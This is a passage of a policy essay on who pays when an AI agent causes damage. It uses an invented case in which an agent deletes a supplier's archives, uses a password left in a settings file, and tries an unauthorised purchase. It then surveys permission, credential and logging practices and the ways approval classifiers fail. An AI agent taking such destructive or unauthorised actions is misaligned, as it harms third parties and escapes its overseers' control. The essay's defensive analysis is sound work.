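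Congress required intent in 1986 because it didn't want to punish careless access, but a recklessness offence would still spare people who had merely been careless. The more troubling objection is that if an engineer's worried message could become evidence in a criminal trial, managers might discourage engineers from writing it or keep outsiders from reading it. This matters because much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies' own reports.

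The SAFE AI Act would require companies to report incidents, which would reduce this problem. Congress could also give companies credit for prompt disclosure. Even so, a criminal offence seems best reserved for cases where someone ignored a specific danger, because a conviction does little to compensate the victim and the threat of one may make everyone less candid.

### A duty on the AI agent itself

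In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when their users tell them to. They worry mainly about "AI henchmen", agents that would carry out illegal orders that many human employees would refuse. They argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or full legal personality.

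An AI agent can't pay damages, so the duty doesn't determine who should compensate the supplier. The duty could still fill the gap in employers' liability left because software owes no duties. If the agent had a duty not to destroy other people's data, breaching it could be a wrong for which the employer had to pay. Legislators would need to state explicitly that the employer is liable, since a duty alone wouldn't make an AI agent an employee.

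Under the proposal, a classifier would also need to check whether an action is legal, and not only whether the user wanted it, because users sometimes want illegal things. If the classifier approved an illegal action, a law-following AI agent would still have to refuse to take it, just as an accountant can't excuse fraud by saying that a colleague approved it.

The best objection is that the law is often unclear. For example, it is unclear whether the AI agent may log in to the supplier's server, although deleting the archives would clearly have been unlawful either way. An AI agent would be nearly useless if it refused whenever a lawyer could raise a doubt, but it would offer little protection if it resolved every doubt in its user's favour. O'Keefe and his co-authors answer partly by concentrating on the most important laws and leaving harder regulatory questions for later. People also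 often act under legal uncertainty, and an AI agent could ask its user before doing something both doubtful and irreversible.

### Relying on existing law and contracts

According to Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), President Trump's administration wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. On September 29, AI companies signed a commitment at the White House that makes each company responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called it "morally binding", but that phrase wouldn't give the supplier a claim in court.

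One respectable argument for waiting to legislate is that judges can adapt negligence law case by case, as they did for railways, cars and electricity without a separate statute for each. Ohm told the senators that this "flexible and adaptable" quality was the genius of the common law, though he also wanted strict liability. A statute that Congress writes in 2026 may no longer fit the products of 2028. Several Republicans at the hearing also worried that new rules would make it harder to compete with China.

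Companies can settle much of the rest by contract. The supplier could require any customer whose AI agent uses its servers to pay for damage the agent causes, and the employer could demand a similar promise from the developer. These companies know more than Congress does about what their archives are worth and which precautions are cheap. If bargaining were easy and cost nothing, it would matter less which company the law made liable first, because the companies could agree to shift the cost to whichever of them could prevent the loss most cheaply.

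But contracts can't protect a company that has never dealt with the employer. If the AI agent had found a password to such a company's server, nobody could have negotiated terms in advance. Stanciuc reports that experts doubt whether American law covers AI agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who pays. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, told Congress that existing law will work well in some respects, but that in others it may penalize the wrong parties and leave victims uncompensated. It warned that courts, which decide only the cases in front of them, may respond slowly.

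Defenders of existing law can reply that a bad statute would be worse than slow courts. A vague one may not even save time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a policy blueprint that includes liability for severe harms. It considers such liability essential to giving the blueprint's other obligations consequences, but criticizes the blueprint for stating it only as a principle. If Congress enacted such a principle, judges would still have to decide what counts as a severe harm and who caused it.

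### The supplier's loss under three proposals

Suppose the AI agent used the employer's own account to delete the supplier's archives, and the supplier claims its $200,000. The outcome of that claim depends on which proposal applies and, in some cases, on why the classifier approved the deletion.

| Proposal | The classifier misread the instruction under its default rules | An administrator had written an exception allowing deletions |
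|---|---|---|
| Developer liability, on the Rhode Island model | The developer pays. | The employer could perhaps have foreseen the harm. If so, the developer escapes and the supplier has to sue the employer under existing law. |
| Operator liability, on the European Parliament's model | The employer pays unless it proves it took due care. The developer may be liable too. | The employer almost certainly pays. |
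| Liability for recklessness, on the Hawley–Murphy model | Probably nobody pays under the bill. | The employer pays only if it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. |

The Rhode Island rule suits the first situation because a person who erased another company's archives to tidy a backup server would have been careless, and the engineer had no particular reason to expect the erasure. The developer can't defend itself by proving that its classifier is better than most people. In the second situation, the supplier would have to argue about what the administrator should have foreseen, and it may spend a lot of money before learning which company to sue.

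The European Parliament's plan would probably not have listed an AI agent that manages storage as high-risk. The employer could therefore try to prove that it had taken care, and would cite the classifier as useful but incomplete evidence, because the employer also let the agent use an account that could delete the originals. As under present law, the supplier could recover less because it carelessly granted that power. The employer could then seek part of what it had paid from the developer.

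Under a recklessness rule, the supplier would ordinarily go uncompensated, because the engineer knew of no danger to the supplier and the developer had provided a classifier that usually works. The rule is better suited to punishing someone who ignores repeated warnings than to compensating the victim of a single incident.

For ordinary property damage, the most workable of these ideas seems to be making the deployer or its insurer pay first, with a right to recover from the developer. The supplier can identify the employer from its own login records but may not know which company made the AI agent. The employer has the session log, the settings and a contract with the developer, so it is much better able than the supplier to argue about why the classifier approved the deletion.

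## Setting up and recording permission before an AI agent runs

A deployer can explain why a classifier approved a deletion only if the deployer can show what it had permitted. Much of that evidence has to exist before the AI agent starts. If no one set a spending limit, for example, there will be no record of one to find later. Setting permissions carefully takes time and sometimes stops useful work, so the deployer has to decide how much care each task needs.

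### Who grants the permission, and for what

A standing permission should come from a named person with the authority to give it. In the invented case, the engineer may decide which old backups to delete, while a manager controls spending and a privacy officer controls the customer records. One task could therefore need three people's permission, which is slow. A small firm can reasonably let one person grant everything, if that person has the authority. An engineer is better off with a signed permission, even though employees may worry that signing makes them the scapegoat, because with nothing in writing the dispute depends on a seven-word instruction.

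The permission should state the task, the systems, the spending limit and the end date. For example, the person granting it could write, "Until 6 a.m. tomorrow, delete backups more than 90 days old on the backup server. Change nothing on any other machine. Spend no more than $500."

Instructions in plain language are easy to write but can be misread. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and seven co-authors, recommends describing the task in plain language but putting the limits on files, accounts and websites into formal rules that ordinary software enforces. For example, a user might write that the AI agent can change one project's folders but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into rules, and the user corrects them before they take effect. However, the user may miss a subtle error in the translation, and the rules may not fit folders created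 later.

A spending limit works best on the payment method itself, because a card with a $500 limit declines a larger charge however the classifier interprets the instruction. The right end date for a permission depends on the job. Permission for one night's work can end the next morning with almost no inconvenience. If the job runs every night, a short permission may expire halfway through, and a manager who has to renew it every week will soon do so without thinking.

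### The AI agent's own credentials

Many people give an AI agent their own password or run it in their own account. If an agent using an engineer's account deletes an archive while the engineer is asleep, the server's log still lists the engineer. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US technical standards agency, says that "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts" and recommends giving each AI agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it.

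NIST also warns against long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that let whoever holds them use a service. These keys often give broad access, and people leave them in settings files and logs. The password in the invented case was also in a settings file.

People still share credentials with AI agents because it is convenient. A separate account takes work to create, and a supplier may offer only one per customer. Separate credentials are even harder for consumers to set up, because NIST says work on standards for credentials that tie an AI agent to its user is in its early phases. But a company can often create a second ordinary account in a few minutes and give it fewer permissions than the engineer's account.

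### From an OAuth token to a delegated credential

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf without getting that person's password. Suppose a traveller wants an online calendar to show the flights they have booked with an airline:

1. The calendar sends the traveller to the airline's login page.
2. The traveller logs in there and agrees to let the calendar read the bookings.
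3. The airline gives the calendar a token, a piece of data that permits this access and nothing more, usually for a limited time.
4. The calendar presents the token with each request, and the airline checks it before sending the bookings.

An extension called OpenID Connect adds an ID token, in which an identity provider such as Google vouches for who the user is. Neither token was designed to show that an AI agent is acting for that user, or what the user asked it to do. South and his co-authors would add two more tokens:

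1. The user logs in to the identity provider and gets the usual ID token.
2. The user registers the AI agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so in the background. An agent-ID token then identifies that particular agent and may describe its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and states what the AI agent may do, when the permission expires, and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.
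4. The AI agent presents its credentials to a service, which verifies them before it grants access.

With this scheme, the supplier's server could verify that the login came from a particular AI agent acting for the engineer, and that the agent had permission to copy files until 6 a.m. but not to delete them.

The delegation token proves that someone with the engineer's signing key approved those limits for that agent, and that nobody has altered them since. This would settle many disputes about who sent the AI agent. The token doesn't prove that the engineer read the limits or had the employer's authority to approve them. It also doesn't show that the supplier agreed to the access, or that a given deletion was a sensible way to do the job. An AI agent misled by a malicious web page can still present a valid token.

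Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the sender to prove that it also holds a matching secret key.

The scheme also has practical drawbacks. The user may have to sign in separately to every service, and the identity provider can build up a record of everything the AI agent does. The supplier must enforce the limits on its own systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a later white paper, still lists delegated authority and access control at scale among the difficult long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

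### Which acts a person must approve

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer. At 30 seconds each, a person would need six hours to review them, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which a thief sends login requests until the tired victim approves one. But if no human approves any actions, nobody has agreed to the specific ones that matter most.

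It makes sense to save a person's approval for acts that are hard to undo, cost more than the limit, change somebody else's system or give personal data to a new recipient. On the night in question, that would have meant about three approval requests. Anthropic lets users and administrators write "ask" rules, which force a prompt even in auto mode. These rules match a command as written, so the agent may be able to do the same thing with a command they don't cover. Running the agent from an account that can't delete files is a more dependable way to prevent deletions.

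The main problem with these requests at night is that they wait until somebody wakes up. A company could pay someone to be on call, but a full backup server rarely justifies that. Before going home, the engineer could instead approve a plan to delete backups more than 90 days old, then order one month of storage if the server is still over 80% full. Users also seem to read plans more carefully than single commands.

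Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026). Approving the whole type reduces interruptions but creates a standing permission, so the record should show which option the user chose. When a model reviews actions instead, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's products make extra model calls, which some customers pay for.

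### Telling outside sites that an AI agent is calling

A browser's user-agent string can include the name of an AI agent, but anyone can put any name there. South and his co-authors therefore consider it inadequate as proof and prefer a credential that the site can verify. They also suggest that a site could direct all AI agents to a section built for them, where they would present their credentials. The site would do this through robots.txt, a file in which websites ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. This would work only if many websites and developers adopted it.

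If an AI agent identifies itself, the supplier can offer it a suitable account and find the right person to call if something goes wrong. The employer also gains evidence that it hid nothing. But the supplier may refuse the agent access, as Amazon did with Muse, while agents that don't identify themselves get in. The supplier also learns which customers use AI and could treat them differently.

An AI agent that works through the user's own browser may send the browser's normal identifying label, which doesn't disclose the agent, without anyone intending to deceive. But if a company changes the label after a site has blocked its agent, the change is evidence that the company knew the site's owner objected.

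When an AI agent will deal with a supplier, the employer should identify the agent to the supplier and ask for written permission, because the two companies have to work together anyway. The employer has less reason to do this when the agent only occasionally visits a public web page. In both cases, the employer should record the decision and who made it.

### Withdrawing permission

Closing the session may not end the permission. A token may still work, an allow rule may remain in the settings, and a storage plan may renew automatically. Whoever withdraws permission should therefore stop the session, revoke the credentials, remove the rules and tell any outside company that has been dealing with the AI agent. If the storage company isn't told, it might reasonably keep treating the agent's orders as the employer's.

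Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer whether the user has revoked it. If a user revokes a 24-hour token after one hour, the token could still work at such a service for another 23 hours. A 15-minute token limits this gap to 15 minutes, but the AI agent then has to keep renewing it all night, and a fault at the issuer stops the work. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

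Machine approval can also continue after an employer decides to end it. In older versions of Claude Code, a session already running in auto mode stayed in it after an administrator turned the mode off for the whole organization. In newer versions, the session leaves auto mode once the administrator's setting reaches it. An employer that hasn't updated the product could therefore have a classifier still approving actions hours after banning machine approval.

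Withdrawing permission affects only later actions. It doesn't retrieve customer records already sent or cancel a signed contract, and stopping abruptly partway through a large transfer can leave files in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. A sensible arrangement lets many people pause the work but only a few cancel it.

### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

NIST has no finished standard for AI agents' identity and authorization. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to apply existing standards such as OAuth to AI agents and produce a practice guide. The draft's questions include how an AI agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how a company can give it only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. *Advancing Standards for Agent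 Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed its August post with another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on October 27.

The project will start with AI agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This order helps the employer more than the supplier, which has to deal with an agent that someone else set up.

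Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on January 22, 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance to organisations on deploying AI agents responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the first of the framework's four parts is assessing risks and setting bounds on them. An update on May 20 added case studies and advice on third-party agents and on automation bias. People with this bias trust a machine's answer too readily, which is a good reason not to treat a hurried click as careful approval.

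CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide, so departing from it doesn't by itself break the law. But a claimant could cite either government's guidance as evidence of the precautions a careful company would take.

### What the record should contain

The record should include the permission itself and, for each action that mattered, the following:

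| Entry | What to keep | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | The instruction and every later message, with times | What the user asked for or prohibited |
| Mode | Whether a person or a classifier approved actions, any changes during the session, and who or what set the mode | Whether anyone chose machine approval |
| Rules | A copy of the rules in force at that moment, with their authors and dates | Whose wording allowed the action |
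| Classifier | Its version, the material it received, its verdict and any reason | Whether it found consent or merely found no rule against the action |
| Action | The exact command, its target, the time and the result | What happened |
| Credential | The account or token's identifier, limits and expiry date, but not the secret itself | Whose access the AI agent used |

Existing products provide much of this. OpenAI says Codex can export users' prompts, approval decisions and the results of actions. Its example configuration has a separate setting for logging prompts, and a deployer should check that setting before it needs the prompts. In the Codex app, the record of an automatic review can also include a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorization. OpenAI's own rules also include short written justifications, which take a minute to write and could save an investigator a long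 search. One rule's justification is that it allows staff to inspect proposed code changes without altering them.

Recording the classifier's version in Claude Code takes more effort. Users of recent versions can choose a different model as the classifier, and the product may switch models if the usual one is unavailable. To find out which model was used, the user has to start the session with a debugging log. If the check happens on a server, the log may not name the model. A deployer that needs this information should test what its log contains before relying on it.

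An AI agent that can edit the log can spoil the evidence, even by accident during a clean-up. Claude Code's default rules tell the classifier to block changes to session transcripts, but the classifier could get this wrong too. Copying each entry immediately to a machine the agent can't reach is safer. Booth and colleagues ask how to make logs tamper-proof and link each action to a human authorization.

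Keeping everything is risky because prompts may contain passwords or customers' details, and a court can order the company to hand over the log. The company can limit the sensitive data in the log by removing secrets and by keeping records of the permission, verdicts and credentials longer than the full text of the files the AI agent read.

### How common failures appear in the record

When a broad allow rule lets an action through, the record shows a matching rule and no classifier verdict, because the classifier never received the action. The most important facts are then who wrote the rule and when. Claude Code drops some of the broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command, when a session enters auto mode, and restores them when the session leaves that mode. A user who switches out of auto mode can therefore restore a dangerous rule, and a log that doesn't record mode changes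 won't show it.

If the default mode changes and nobody notices, the record shows the mode as "auto" and its source as the product's built-in setting, with no person's name. The product's version number will usually have changed since the last session when people approved actions. This could happen to a company on Claude Code's Enterprise plan that relied on Manual mode as the default and then installed an update. An administrator can prevent it by setting the mode explicitly, which also puts a name in the record.

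If a permission lasts longer than its task, the credential can still appear in the log after the work should have ended. Suppose a data migration finished on March 31 and its account deleted files on June 12. The deletion was plainly outside the permission if the permission ended on March 31, but if it had no end date, the employer has to argue about whether anybody still wanted the account to remain active.

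A lost instruction is harder to detect than a borrowed password, which produces actions in the name of someone who was elsewhere. The user may have written "don't touch the supplier's files", but the product may have dropped that message when it condensed the conversation. The session log will then contain the limit, but the material the classifier received will not. An investigator can find the omission only if the record includes both the log and that material.

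### The night at the backup server, with permission in place

Suppose the employer had taken these steps. The head of infrastructure would have signed the permission above, which covers old backups on the backup server, sets a $500 limit and ends at 6 a.m. The supplier would have agreed in writing that the AI agent may copy files through its own account, which can't delete anything. The agent would have a payment card with a $500 limit, and any transfer of customer records to a new company would need the privacy officer's approval.

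If an AI agent logs in to a supplier's server with an account that can copy files but not delete them, and uses it to copy files, the login is clearly authorized. If the agent tries to delete files, the attempt fails and appears in the log.

These steps wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from using a supplier technician's password left in the settings file, so the employer would need to remove it beforehand. NIST warns that AI agents may find and use such forgotten credentials. But if the agent used the password, the record would show a credential that the permission didn't list, and nobody could plausibly say that the employer had authorized the login.

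The card declines the $4,800 order. If the storage company would send an invoice instead, the card limit doesn't help, so the employer needs to have told the company beforehand that automated orders can't exceed $500. A one-month plan at a twelfth of the yearly price would cost $400, and the head of infrastructure would clearly have authorized that order if the permission had included buying storage by the month. As written, the permission limits spending but doesn't specify what the agent may buy, and the employer should add that.

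The transfer of customer records waits until morning, when the privacy officer can check the storage company's guarantees and contract. If the officer approves the transfer, the log will contain a person's decision about that company and those records.

The server may still be fairly full at 6 a.m., and two people must deal with requests before starting their other work. For a routine clean-up, these drawbacks are probably worth accepting to avoid a $200,000 claim, but if a company demanded the same paperwork for every temporary file, its staff would soon find ways to avoid it.
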